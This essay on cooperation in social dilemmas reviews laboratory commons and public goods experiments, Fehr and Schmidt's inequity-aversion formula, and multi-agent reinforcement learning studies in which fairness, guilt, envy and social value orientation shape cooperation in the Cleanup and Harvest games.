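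When costs carry over, the best joint plan is for each player to order 6 tokens in every round. Two selfish players who think ahead instead race to buy tokens while they are cheap. In equilibrium, each orders about 34 in the first round, 16 in the second and 8 in the third, and by the seventh they order none. They earn 76% of what the best plan would pay. When the price resets every round, selfish players earn about 94%. So we should expect pairs to do worse when costs carry over, even if they are no greedier or more confused.

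Herr, Gardner and Walker (1997), in *An Experimental Study of Time-Independent and Time-Dependent Externalities in the Commons*, report that efficiency tended to be lower when costs carried over. They also describe much of the behaviour as "temporally myopic". Selfishness alone can't explain myopic choices, because a selfish player in equilibrium still takes account of the higher prices he will have to pay himself, which a myopic player overlooks. Confusion or lack of skill can explain such choices.

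The early results were less clear. Pairs whose costs carried over earned about what the theory predicts for selfish players, while groups whose prices reset earned well below the prediction. Experience raised earnings in both cases, but by less when costs carried over. This would fit the skill view if delayed effects are harder to learn from, but the comparison included only six series of games for the pairs in each condition.

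*Mitigating the Tragedy of the Commons through Cooperation* (1997) reports another harvesting experiment that separated immediate harm from harm that carried over to later rounds. In groups of two to five "firms", repeated interaction usually led firms to harvest less. This restraint let the resource usefully support more firms when the harm was immediate, but not when it carried over. Still, firms seldom drove the stock to extinction, even when it started small.

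Fast regrowth can remove the dilemma, as it did in the example of the two fishers, where the fish doubled every season. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *The social and ecological determinants of common pool resource sustainability*, built a game in which selfish players preserve the resource indefinitely in equilibrium if it regrows fast enough, and use it up if it regrows slowly. In the laboratory, fast regrowth was necessary for success but did not guarantee it.

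Who was in the group made the difference. Before the game, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured how willing each person was to follow a rule that cost them money. In the earlier version of their paper (2013), they report that grouping people with others of their own type helped groups manage the resource.

This is some of the best evidence for the norms view, because the task involved an arbitrary written rule and nobody else's earnings, so concern for inequality can't explain why people followed the rule at a cost. Kimbrough and his co-author had already used the task to sort people into groups for public goods games without telling them. Groups of rule-followers kept contributing, while contributions declined among rule-breakers. In unsorted groups, the two types behaved alike. Willingness to follow rules therefore seems to sustain cooperation only when the others share it, which fits Bicchieri's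 account of norms.

But the norms view does not explain why regrowth also matters. Rule-followers would have no obvious reason to give up on a slow-growing resource unless they believed the others would. The self-interested account explains the effect of regrowth, but it can explain the effect of rule-followers only through people's expectations.

Making a resource easier to sustain can also increase cooperation. In a laboratory game where the resource's survival depended on a threshold, people cooperated more when the threshold was lower. More agreeable people and those with stronger environmental attitudes cooperated more, as a theory of social preferences would predict. People with higher cognitive ability also cooperated more when the game had several equilibria, which suggests that understanding the game mattered as well as kindness.

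### How quickly people can respond

Time can also change a dilemma without changing the payoffs. In the early 1990s, US airlines got a computer system that let them change fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. The US Department of Justice concluded that the system helped them keep prices high, costing consumers up to $2 billion. The airlines could cooperate at their customers' expense because any airline that cut its fares would gain very little before the others followed.

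Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested whether quick responses have this effect. Students in Santa Cruz played Prisoner's Dilemmas for 60 seconds with a partner, then changed partners. In one version, they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and their earnings accumulated continuously. In another, the minute had eight 7.5-second steps, and players saw their partner's choice only at the end of each step. In a third, only the final choice counted.

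Once people had some experience, the median pair spent 89% of the minute in mutual cooperation if they could respond at any moment, 25% if the minute was divided into eight steps, and none if they had only one choice. In later sessions with between two and 60 steps, cooperation rose almost linearly as the steps got shorter. With one-second steps, it came close to the level reached when people could respond at any moment.

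Everybody knew when the minute would end, so strict reasoning backwards should have ruled out cooperation whenever the players could count the steps. Friedman and Oprea explain the result with an idea from the economist Roy Radner, who supposed that people are content with a choice that earns them almost as much as the best one. Let R be 10 and S be 0, and suppose that each player plans to defect at some point and will also defect as soon as possible after his partner does. The best plan is to defect just before the partner. A player who waits too long loses

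(T + P − 10)τ,

where τ (tau) is the time it takes to respond, as a fraction of the minute. He gets 0 where he could have had P, and misses the chance to get T where he was getting 10, but only until he or his partner responds. If he defects too early, by a fraction z of the minute before his partner would have, he loses

(10 − P)(z − τ).

The students took about 0.6 seconds to respond to a defection, or roughly 1% of the minute. Here are the losses for two of the games, when the player who defects too early does so by 22.5 seconds:

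| T and P | When players can respond | Loss from defecting too early | Loss from waiting too long | Median mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 4 | at any moment | 2.19 | 0.08 | 93% |
| 14 and 4 | every 7.5 seconds | 1.50 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 18 and 8 | at any moment | 0.73 | 0.16 | 81% |
| 18 and 8 | every 7.5 seconds | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0% |

When people can respond immediately, they lose almost nothing by trusting a partner for too long. In the last row, they lose four times as much by trusting for too long as by defecting far too early, and cooperation disappears.

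The students behaved much as this explanation suggests. In the continuous game, most pairs that did not start in mutual cooperation reached it within three seconds. Pairs usually kept cooperating until the last few seconds, when one player defected and the other followed. Players who defected before the last ten seconds generally switched back, and the pair resumed cooperating in 85% of those cases.

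Fairness can explain part of this too, because a quick response limits how far behind a trusting player can fall. It is harder for fairness to explain the pairs who made only one choice, because the median pair among them never achieved mutual cooperation. The confused-learner view fits the results even less well. If it were right, practice should have taught people to defect, but after a dozen one-minute games, cooperation in the continuous version was high and steady.

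The assumption of self-interest correctly predicts the effect of response time, provided that people ignore very small gains, but it predicts the effect of a known ending less well. In ordinary repeated games, people cooperate more when the ending is random. But Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues in which players who could respond at any moment cooperated more if they knew when the game would end.

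Quick responses also help groups much less. In *Continuous time and communication in a public-goods experiment*, Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014) had groups of four play for ten minutes, changing their contributions either at any moment or at only ten points. Contributions started low and declined in both versions. When people could also talk freely, those who could respond at any moment soon gave everything and kept doing so, while those with ten decision points cooperated less than half as much.

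The researchers blame the silent groups' failure on poor coordination. Someone who raises his contribution can be sure that a single partner will notice, but in a group of four he has to hope that all three others will take it as an invitation and accept. Talking solves that problem, as we would expect from the norms view, though it worked far better when people could see at once whether the others were keeping their word.

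Cooperation in a fishery depends on how much damage one crew can do before the others notice and respond. Fishers who see each other's boats every day have some of the advantages of the continuous game. A crew that can take most of the stock before anyone finds out is closer to playing a one-shot game.

### Costs now, benefits later

In all these experiments, people received their earnings soon after playing, so later rounds were only minutes away. Real conservation often requires people to give something up now for a benefit that arrives years later, or that somebody else will enjoy.

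A delay makes a public good worth less to anyone who discounts the future. Suppose each dollar contributed pays four people 40 cents each a year later, and they value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. The contributor's own return is then worth 36 cents today instead of 40, and the group's total return is worth $1.44 instead of $1.60. Delaying the cost should instead make contributing more attractive. The economists Felix Kölle and Thomas Lauer varied when the costs and benefits of a public good arrived, and found that people contributed less when the benefits came later.

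Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, tested how delaying the reward affects cooperation. Groups of six had ten rounds to put enough money into a shared climate account, and those that reached the target earned a reward. Some groups would get their reward in cash the next day and others seven weeks later. For the rest, the reward was money for planting trees, which would mainly benefit future generations. Groups cooperated somewhat less when they had to wait seven weeks, and none reached the target when the reward was tree planting.

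Self-interest predicts the failure in the tree condition, because players who contributed toward trees would get nothing back. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts it too, since future generations are not members of the group. A broader concern for other people's welfare should have produced more success. But the tree condition changed who benefited as well as when, so it provides little evidence about patience on its own.

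Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues (2015), in *Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments*, came closer to separating the causes by comparing players who stayed for a whole climate game with players who handed the accumulated problem on to successors. Handing it on made things worse in two ways. People had less reason to care about what happened after they left. Even when the experimenters paid them according to how their successors did, they could not be sure that the successors would show restraint, so their own seemed less worthwhile. The second problem is the same uncertainty about other people that makes large groups and changing stocks difficult, and more patience would not remove it.

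### A fishing pond

Most of these players were students choosing numbers on a screen. In *From the Lab to the Field*, Jan Stoop, Charles Noussair and Daan van Soest (2012) studied recreational fishermen at a private fishing pond. The fishermen were in groups that earned more money when their members caught fewer fish. Unlike most students in public goods games, the fishermen did not cooperate at all.

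The researchers then ran further versions to find out why. The difference came from the activity, not from the kind of people or the absence of a laboratory. People did not cooperate when cooperating meant making less effort to catch fish.

None of the five views predicted this pattern. Self-interest fits the behaviour at the pond but doesn't by itself explain why the same sort of people cooperate with tokens. A fixed dislike of inequality fits the cooperation with tokens, but it should also lead fishermen to cooperate at the pond. The skill view is unlikely to explain the difference, since experienced anglers know how to leave fish in the water. Confusion could explain it if tokens are easier to misunderstand than fish, and the norms view could if people think they should share in a contribution game but catch fish on a fishing trip.

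The men presumably came to the pond because they enjoy fishing, so by holding back they may also have given up more than the money at stake. That would make the pond a harsher dilemma than the laboratory game, and the two less comparable than they seem. The Brazilian fishers whose choice of nets was consistent with their generosity in Fehr and Leibbrandt's game had more reason to hold back, because they fished for a living and the young fish they spared could be next year's catch.

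## Does fairness still produce cooperation when agents must learn over time?

When people's choices change the next round, fairness can explain restraint only if people compare what everyone earns over a long enough period. Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't specify a period. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, a 2018 paper by Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, goes further, stating that models from behavioural economics can explain cooperation only in "unrealistic stateless matrix games", in which one round doesn't change the conditions of the next. The researchers adapted the formula for agents that learn in a changing world, and their agents cooperated more.

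### Does the original formula need a stateless game?

Taken literally, the complaint is too strong. Fehr and Schmidt already applied their formula to games with several stages, such as the ultimatum game and the public goods game with punishment. The payoffs in the formula can also be totals. Consider again the two fishers whose stock grows by a factor of 1.5 between seasons. A greedy fisher beside a restrained one lands 6.06 in all and his neighbour lands 3.31, a gap of 2.75. If both hold back, each lands 5.75. The fisher prefers to hold back if

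6.06 − 2.75β ≤ 5.75,

which requires a guilt weight β of only about 0.11. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 70% of people have at least that much.

Suppose he considers only the first season. He earns 4 and his neighbour earns 2 if he is greedy, and they earn 2 each if he holds back. He holds back only if 4 − 2β ≤ 2, so β must be at least 1, and Fehr and Schmidt assume that nobody feels that much guilt. How far ahead he looks therefore determines whether he is easy or impossible to restrain.

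Guilt doesn't remove a fisher's fear that his neighbour will be greedy. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) shows that a player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma weighs guilt by the chance that his partner cooperates, and envy by the chance that his partner defects. A fisher with an envy weight α of 1 and a guilt weight β of 0.6 who compares totals should hold back only if he thinks his neighbour is at least 72% likely to do the same.

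So the formula applies to a fishery once somebody decides which catches to compare. That decision matters even for people who look far ahead. If two fishers take turns at the better spot, one catches more than the other each season, but their totals are equal after every second season. The formula also assumes that the players know what each policy would earn, when in fact they have to learn from catches as they come in. An economist could in principle turn any such game into a table by listing every policy, but for most Markov games the table would be impossibly large.

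### A running comparison

Hughes and colleagues begin with the problem that rewards arrive at different moments. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one a second later, a comparison at each instant would make the first agent look rich and then poor. They therefore give every agent j a running score, which adds each new reward and lets old ones fade:

eⱼ(t) = δλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t).

Here r is the reward at step t, δ is the discount factor, and λ is a number the researchers choose. If δλ were 0.9, for example, an apple would add 1 to the score when the agent ate it, and 0.35 of that would remain ten steps later.

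The scores then replace the payoffs in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. In a group of N, agent i receives this at every step:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

The sums run over the other agents. The second and third terms are intrinsic rewards. Here they are always penalties, the second for being behind other agents and the third for being ahead of them. The agents can see everyone's score.

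Each agent learned separately using a method called actor-critic. The agent has two parts: a critic, which estimates future reward from what the agent currently sees, and an actor, which chooses actions. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action if the rewards over the next few steps, plus the critic's estimate of the rewards after that, exceed the critic's original estimate. The fairness penalties count as part of the reward, so they affect both the critic's estimates and the actor's choices.

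As a check, the researchers built small versions of the dictator game. In one, an agent could press a button to send its uneaten apples to another agent. Selfish agents never pressed it, while guilty agents often did. In another, envious agents destroyed a richer agent's apples even though they gained none.

### Cleanup and Harvest

With five players, a payoff table becomes unwieldy. Hughes and colleagues instead use a Schelling diagram, in which one line shows what a player earns by cooperating and another what he earns by defecting, for each possible number of cooperators among the others. For the two fishers, the defection line would run from 4 beside a greedy neighbour to 6.06 beside a restrained one, and the cooperation line from 3.31 to 5.75. The gap between the lines at the left end, where nobody else cooperates, is fear, and the gap at the right end, where everyone else does, is greed.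 In a Stag Hunt, the lines cross.

A sequential social dilemma with many players must meet three conditions. Every player must prefer universal cooperation to universal defection, and to cooperating while everyone else defects. Defecting must bring a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, when most others do, or in both cases. The two-player definition also has a condition about taking turns, which this one omits. The dilemma is intertemporal if a defecting policy brings the highest reward over every sufficiently short time horizon.

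The researchers built one dilemma of each main type. In both, an apple gives a reward of 1, and each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window of the map. Any agent can fire a beam that reduces another agent's reward by 50 and the firing agent's by 1.

Cleanup is a public goods dilemma. Apples grow in an orchard, while waste builds up in a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Each game starts just above that level, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans. An agent earns nothing for cleaning and has to leave the orchard to do it.

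Harvest is a commons dilemma much like the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, except that the beam fines agents instead of removing them. How fast an apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares:

| Other apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |

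A game lasts 1,000 steps. An agent that harvests everything in a dense patch gets a lot of food briefly, but the patch stays bare for the rest of the game.

To draw the Schelling diagrams, the researchers had to force agents to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small reward for the group's success. The diagrams showed that both games met the definition of a social dilemma.

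### Guilt cleans the river and envy guards the orchard

Selfish agents failed in both games. Hughes and colleagues then tested guilt and envy separately:

| | Guilty agents | Envious agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | much larger harvests; two of the five did most of the cleaning | no improvement |
| Harvest | a small improvement | a large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

Guilt helps in Cleanup because an agent that has eaten more apples than the others can close the gap by cleaning the river, which makes apples grow for them. Envy doesn't help, because fining the agents that eat apples doesn't make the river any cleaner.

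Guilt is a poor guide in Harvest because which agent is ahead depends on where the apples are, and that changes constantly. An envious agent, however, has a reason to fine whoever is eating fastest, and the fine immediately makes overeating unprofitable. This is Fehr and Schmidt's result about a determined punisher, applied to a setting where the stock changes over time.

The fines also wiped out a large part of what the agents had saved, because each one reduces the group's reward by the equivalent of 51 apples. People in Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's experiment likewise lost most of their gains when they could fine each other but not talk.

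However, an agent gave up only 0.02 points of reward for each point it removed by fining another, about a tenth of what people paid in Fehr and Gächter's public goods game and a twenty-fifth of what they paid on Janssen's grid of tokens. At that rate, Fehr and Schmidt's condition for a lone punisher in a group of five requires an envy weight of only about 0.09. It is therefore unsurprising that one envious agent could police Harvest, and we can learn little from it about fisheries where people lose a lot by confronting a neighbour.

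### Why the timing of the penalty matters

A learner that receives a reward has to work out which of its past actions contributed to it, a problem called temporal credit assignment (Du et al.). This is very hard in Harvest. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1 immediately, but it also makes apples less likely to regrow on nearby squares. The resulting loss is spread over hundreds of later steps and shared with four other agents who are also eating.

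Hughes and colleagues propose that fairness works as an "early warning system". As soon as an agent is greedy, it pulls ahead and guilt penalises it. Envious agents fall behind at the same moment, so they fire then. Neither kind of agent needs to know anything about apples in the distant future.

To test this, they delivered the fairness penalties late. The agents disliked inequality as much as before, and the same actions would have reduced it, but delayed guilt no longer produced cooperation in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest.

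This is the most informative experiment in the paper. In Fehr and Schmidt's account, people know what they and others will receive, and fairness changes which outcome they prefer, so a short delay in feeling guilty should hardly matter. The delay mattered a great deal to these agents, so fairness must have been helping them learn. Fairness may also have changed which outcome they preferred, since even a perfectly timed penalty would be useless if it were too small to outweigh the reward from the apple.

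The paper's own theoretical argument runs into this problem. Ignore the future, and let each defector earn d and each cooperator a smaller amount c. If nearly everyone else cooperates, guilt costs a defector β(d − c). Cooperating then beats defecting only if

β(d − c) > d − c,

so β has to exceed 1. Hughes and colleagues require only that the weight be positive, which is not enough. It is the same limit that the fisher met when he considered only the first season.

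Yet their guilty agents succeeded with a β of 0.05. The running score probably explains how. An agent that eats an apple pays for its lead at once, pays a little less at the next step, and goes on paying until the lead fades or the others catch up. If nobody catches up, the payments total

β/(1 − δλ),

leaving discounting aside. If δλ were 0.96, a β of 0.05 would cost the agent 1.25 apples for every apple it ate alone. That is past the point at which, by Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a person would burn money.

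Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose report in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) that agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating in Cleanup, which was perfectly fair but left the group with nothing.

### Are these human amounts of envy and guilt?

Hughes and colleagues tried many weights and got their best results with an envy weight (α) of 5 and a guilt weight (β) of 0.05. We can't compare these numbers directly with Fehr and Schmidt's, because the running score penalises agents repeatedly for the same lead. But the best envy weight was 100 times the best guilt weight, a much larger ratio than in people. People's average envy is less than three times their average guilt in Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution, and about 1.4 times in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis.

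The researchers searched for weights on envy and guilt that produced cooperation. Their success shows that some amount of envy or guilt can help agents cooperate over time, but not whether the amounts people have would do so. Testing that would require fixing the weights in advance, as Fehr and Schmidt tried to do with their ultimatum data.

Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, because they keep helping agents that never help in return. Guilt therefore worked in Cleanup only when a large share of the group had it. Agents that learn to influence other learners, such as those Duque and colleagues built, don't have this weakness, because they become less helpful when the interaction has gone badly for them.

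### Newer tests of the same agents

Mohamed and colleagues trained inequity-averse agents with a newer learning method, PPO, and compared them with selfish agents that used the same method. They chose the weights in a few trial runs and then trained fresh agents eight times. These are the average harvests, after subtracting fines:

| | Selfish | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, five agents | 248 | 964 |
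| Harvest, seven agents | 211 | −1,935 |

The result for Cleanup held up. The researchers' search also produced similar weights, with a β of 0.03 and no envy in groups of three and seven. But fairness worked less well in larger groups. Inequity-averse agents collected 820 apples in groups of three and only 345 in groups of seven.

In Harvest, the agents fined one another so much that the group's average score was far below zero. Scores varied enormously between training runs, with a 95% interval of about 4,600 either side of the average, so fairness did not always end in disaster. The set-up also differed from the original, which had five agents and gave them a narrower view of the map. Even so, envy seems an unreliable way to protect a commons when agents can fine one another at little loss to themselves and have no agreement about when to do it.

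A two-player experiment suggests that disliking inequality gives agents little reason to stop overharvesting when both do it at the same rate. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, found that two inequity-averse agents in Harvest together collected 0.43 apples per step, fewer than the 0.49 collected by two selfish agents. That comparison rests on a single training run for each kind of agent. But the selfish pair scored 0.99 on a measure of equality that runs from 0 to 1. Both agents were overharvesting at the same rate, so inequality hardly arose.

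*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) notes that fairness is about how agents divide their returns, not how large the total is. A group can therefore share its returns equally and still ruin a commons. In Cleanup, guilt can affect behaviour as soon as one agent cleans while another eats, because their returns are then unequal. But some agent has to clean first, because if nobody cleans the river, everyone is equally hungry. Hughes and colleagues accept this, and argue that guilt works in Cleanup because the agents' earliest behaviour happens to include some cleaning.

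### Agents that want different divisions

Psychologists describe how people like to divide things between themselves and others by their social value orientation. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a target for learning agents. They express any division as an angle,

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

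using running scores like those of Hughes and colleagues. An agent with everything sees an angle of 0°, an agent with the same as the others sees 45°, and an agent with nothing while others eat sees 90°. Each agent has a preferred angle and loses reward in proportion to its distance from that angle. An agent that prefers 45° therefore dislikes both being ahead and being behind, much like Fehr and Schmidt's fair-minded person.

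McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time. In some populations every agent had the same preferred angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. The agents played Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. The table gives the group's total reward, with equality in brackets where the total is large enough for it to mean much:

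| Preferred angle | Cleanup | Harvest with patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0° for all | −10 | 588 (0.90) |
| 45° for all | 1 | 666 (0.97) |
| 45° on average, varied | 6 | 764 (0.95) |
| 75° on average, varied | 1,939 (0.87) | 1,168 (0.76) |
| 90° for all | 564 (0.41) | 1,553 (0.29) |

Agents that wanted equal shares got them in Harvest but collected only slightly more than selfish agents, and in Cleanup they collected almost nothing. This is consistent with the success of guilt in Cleanup, because the egalitarian agents minded being behind as much as being ahead, which gave them a reason not to clean while others ate. McKee and colleagues also chose the strength of the preference by testing it on altruists, so a different strength might have suited the egalitarians better.

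Groups made up entirely of altruists had the opposite problem, because each agent wanted the others to have all the apples, but altruism can succeed only if someone eats. Most of the agents worked, and a few ate nearly all the apples.

McKee and colleagues conclude that variety helps. Median returns were higher in varied populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 compared with 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 compared with 4.2 in Cleanup. But most of the uniform populations had extreme preferences, and few of the varied ones came close to those extremes. The fairest comparison is between the two rows with an average of 45°, where variety made little difference. No uniform population preferred 75°, so the excellent result in Cleanup could come from being very generous without being completely selfless, rather than from variety. The evidence for variety is better in Harvest, where generous populations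 with a wider spread of angles had somewhat higher median returns. The researchers found no such effect in Cleanup.

Variety may have a different benefit. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found that agents trained against partners with varied orientations adapted their behaviour to the partner they were playing, and sometimes coped better with unfamiliar ones.

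### Comparing prospects instead of past rewards

The running score contains a systematic error. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poorer than one that has just eaten, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. A fair-minded person would also consider what each agent can expect to receive.

Wei and colleagues gave their agents a utility that depends on future rewards. If X is an agent's own discounted reward from now on and Y is the other agent's, its utility is

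(sX^ρ + (1 − s)Y^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where s is the agent's selfishness and a lower ρ means a stronger dislike of inequality. They tested it in a harder version of Cleanup, where cleaning failed half the time. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten training runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents and none for selfish ones.

Altruism may explain much of the agents' success. The successful agents had an s of 0.3, so they put more weight on the other agent's apples than on their own. When the researchers varied the two motives separately in Cleanup, altruism increased the total amount of cleaning, while fairness mostly affected who did it. In Harvest, a stronger dislike of inequality changed little until it became extreme, and even then it did not solve the problem.

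*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* also criticises methods that reward fairness at each moment and neglect the whole course of play. Its agents maximise the logarithm of their own long-run reward plus a weight times the logarithm of everyone else's. With logarithms, losing an apple matters more to someone who has few. For two players, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the weight is at least

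log(T/R) / log(R/S),

which comes to about 0.10 for the fishers whose stock grows by a factor of 1.5. That is close to the guilt weight of 0.11 they needed when they compared totals. A third group of agents aims at α-fairness, a family of goals that ranges from a large total to the good of the worst-off. In Harvest, these agents kept a stable supply of apples until the end of the game, according to *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026).

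In most of these methods, agents know what the others earn, which real fishers rarely do. Each agent that Mohamed and colleagues designed instead learns from its own experience which events are rewarding, watches what happens to the others, and estimates what it would have earned in their place. It can also add an estimate of what it would earn next from the other agent's position.

In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents with both abilities did better than those that saw everyone's true rewards:

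| | True past rewards | Estimated rewards and prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Total harvest | 964 | 1,353 |
| Harvest of the poorest agent | 96 | 251 |

Each agent got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Agents that simply valued one another's gains produced more apples (1,530), but their poorest member got nothing.

Comparing prospects is the better idea of fairness, but it is harder to learn, and the improvement depended on seeing the whole map. When each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window, as in the original Cleanup, the agents that estimated prospects harvested no apples without memory and only about 400 with it. They still estimated past rewards accurately, but they misjudged what others could expect in parts of the map they couldn't see, and so reacted to inequalities that didn't exist. Agents without memory that saw true past rewards and did not look ahead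 still collected 573 apples.

### When equal shares are the wrong standard

All these experiments gave every agent the same opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* used a ten-agent version of Harvest in which an apple was worth 0.5 to half of the agents and 1.5 to the rest, and the beam removed an agent for 25 steps. Under the formula of Hughes and colleagues, the poorer agents stopped moving, and the richer ones ate the remaining apples. With a preferred angle of 45°, the poorer agents aimed their beams at the richer ones, because removing them narrowed the gap. In both cases, an agent could do its share to preserve the apples and still count as unfairly rich.

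To fix this, the researchers instead compare where each agent's running score falls between its own lowest and highest scores so far. They also give agents with more influence over the group stronger social motives, and let agents estimate distant agents' scores from what nearby agents tell them. With these changes, both types cooperated more in the game with unequal apples, and the poorer agents no longer singled out the richer ones.

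The remedy replaces equal shares with a standard under which agents may keep the advantages they started with. That may be right for irrigators who share out water according to land, but it is harder to defend for an agent that has done badly all along because others exploited it. That agent's best score is low, so a slightly better day looks like success, and the others have little reason to feel guilty.

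## Do artificial agents cooperate for the reasons people do?

When agents motivated by guilt clean a river, we learn that guilt could be enough to make a group clean it, but not that people clean rivers out of guilt. Researchers have also got agents to cooperate in Clean Up, a game with a river and an orchard, by rewarding them for copying how helpful the others are, for influencing what the others do next, or for reaching a preferred ratio between their own apples and everyone else's. Since each of these motives works, we can't infer from an agent's success which of them people have, if any.

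To find out, researchers need people to play a game in which different motives predict different behaviour. Hertz and colleagues expect agents to supply predictions, and human data to show where the agents' rewards, attention or memory need changing. But human data are scarce, and most studies of Clean Up have used only artificial agents. The main exception is *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compared people with reputation-seeking agents.

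### People at the river

The experiment had 120 participants at University College London, in 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 games of about two minutes, seven in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and a row of coloured bars showed how much each of the five had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, the other four players all looked the same, and each player saw only their own bar. Half of the groups played the identifiable condition first. Players were paid £15 plus half a penny per point, and earned about £31 on average.

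| Average per game | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | F for people | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 199.4 | 422 | 299 |
| Points earned by the group | 1,227 | 982 | 89.4 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 29.4 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 138.4 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

F is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the remaining variation. All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), although they came from only 24 groups.

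When people were anonymous, they cleaned 85% as much as when the others could identify them, and their groups earned 80% as much. Hughes and colleagues' claim that anonymity "destroys cooperation" is therefore too strong. Anonymity reduced the agents' earnings far more, to 56% of what they earned when identifiable. The agents' version of the game had different rates of pollution and apple growth, so the levels aren't comparable with people's, but the model evidently captures the direction of the effect better than its size.

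The researchers also conclude that people and agents both solved the problem by taking turns and not by dividing the river into territories. For people, the evidence for turn-taking is thin. The score is 1 minus the average of a penalty for going back to the river too soon. The penalty is 1 if the same person also took the previous turn, 0.75 if one other turn came in between, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three and 0 for more. If a random one of the five went each time, the score would average

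1 − (0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.128 × 0.5 + 0.1024 × 0.25) = 0.59.

People scored 0.62 and 0.58, close to random order in both conditions. The small rise could mean that more group members did some cleaning, without anyone waiting for a turn. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for 29% of the effect of identifiability on people's earnings.

The agents' 0.75 is more convincing. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easy to learn because apples run short soon after a cleaner leaves the river, so seeing one leave is a useful warning. An agent that starts by moving at random seldom stays in one patch of the river, so it has little chance to learn what a territory is worth.

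Groups earned about as much in their last game under each condition as in their first, so players did not noticeably learn as they went on. If cleaning were a mistake that players gradually correct, which is how confusion explains giving in public goods games, we would expect anonymous groups to do worse over time. But the mistake may have reduced their earnings too little for them to notice.

### How much did cleaning cost?

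Hughes and colleagues sorted players after the fact, counting those who cleaned for at least 76 steps as cooperators. These are the average numbers of apples that a player picked:

| | Apples |
|---|---|
| Does not clean, while the other four do | 466 |
| Cleans, and so do the other four | 372 |
| Cleans, while the other four do not | 150 |
| Does not clean, and neither does anybody else | 110 |

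Players in this game are tempted to leave the cleaning to others (greed), but they have no incentive to refuse when everyone else refuses (fear), because a player in that position does better by cleaning. This makes the game a five-player version of Chicken. Some cleaning therefore needs no social motive, which may be one reason so much of it continued when players were anonymous.

Cleaning also seems to have reduced a player's own harvest very little on average. A player who cleaned for one step more than the group's average picked 0.97 fewer apples than the average, but when a group's average rose by one step, each member picked 3.69 more. If both figures reflect cause and effect, one extra step of cleaning by one player brings everyone 0.74 apples by raising the average by a fifth of a step. It also loses the cleaner 0.78 apples by putting him four fifths of a step further above the average,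 so he ends up with 0.04 fewer. Each of the others gains 0.93 in total, because they also fall a fifth of a step further below the average.

These figures are correlations, and groups that clean a lot may contain better players. But if the figures are even roughly right, a typical participant would have lost almost nothing by cleaning a little more, whereas someone who contributes a coin in a public goods game with a return of 0.4 loses 0.6 of a coin. A weak motive can change what a nearly indifferent person does, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much people care about their reputations.

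### A reward for doing one's share

The agents received this extra reward at every step:

−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0).

Here c is a running score of the agent's own cleaning, which fades by 3% a step, and c̄ is the group's average. This is Fehr and Schmidt's formula with contributions in place of payoffs. Each agent had an α between 2.4 and 3.0 and a β between 0.16 and 0.20, so it was penalised heavily for cleaning less than the average and lightly for cleaning more.

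The change matters because a free rider has more apples than the other players but has done less cleaning. The heavy penalty therefore falls on the player who would feel guilt in Fehr and Schmidt's theory. It is about 15 times as large as the penalty on the player who would feel envy, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy is at least as strong as guilt.

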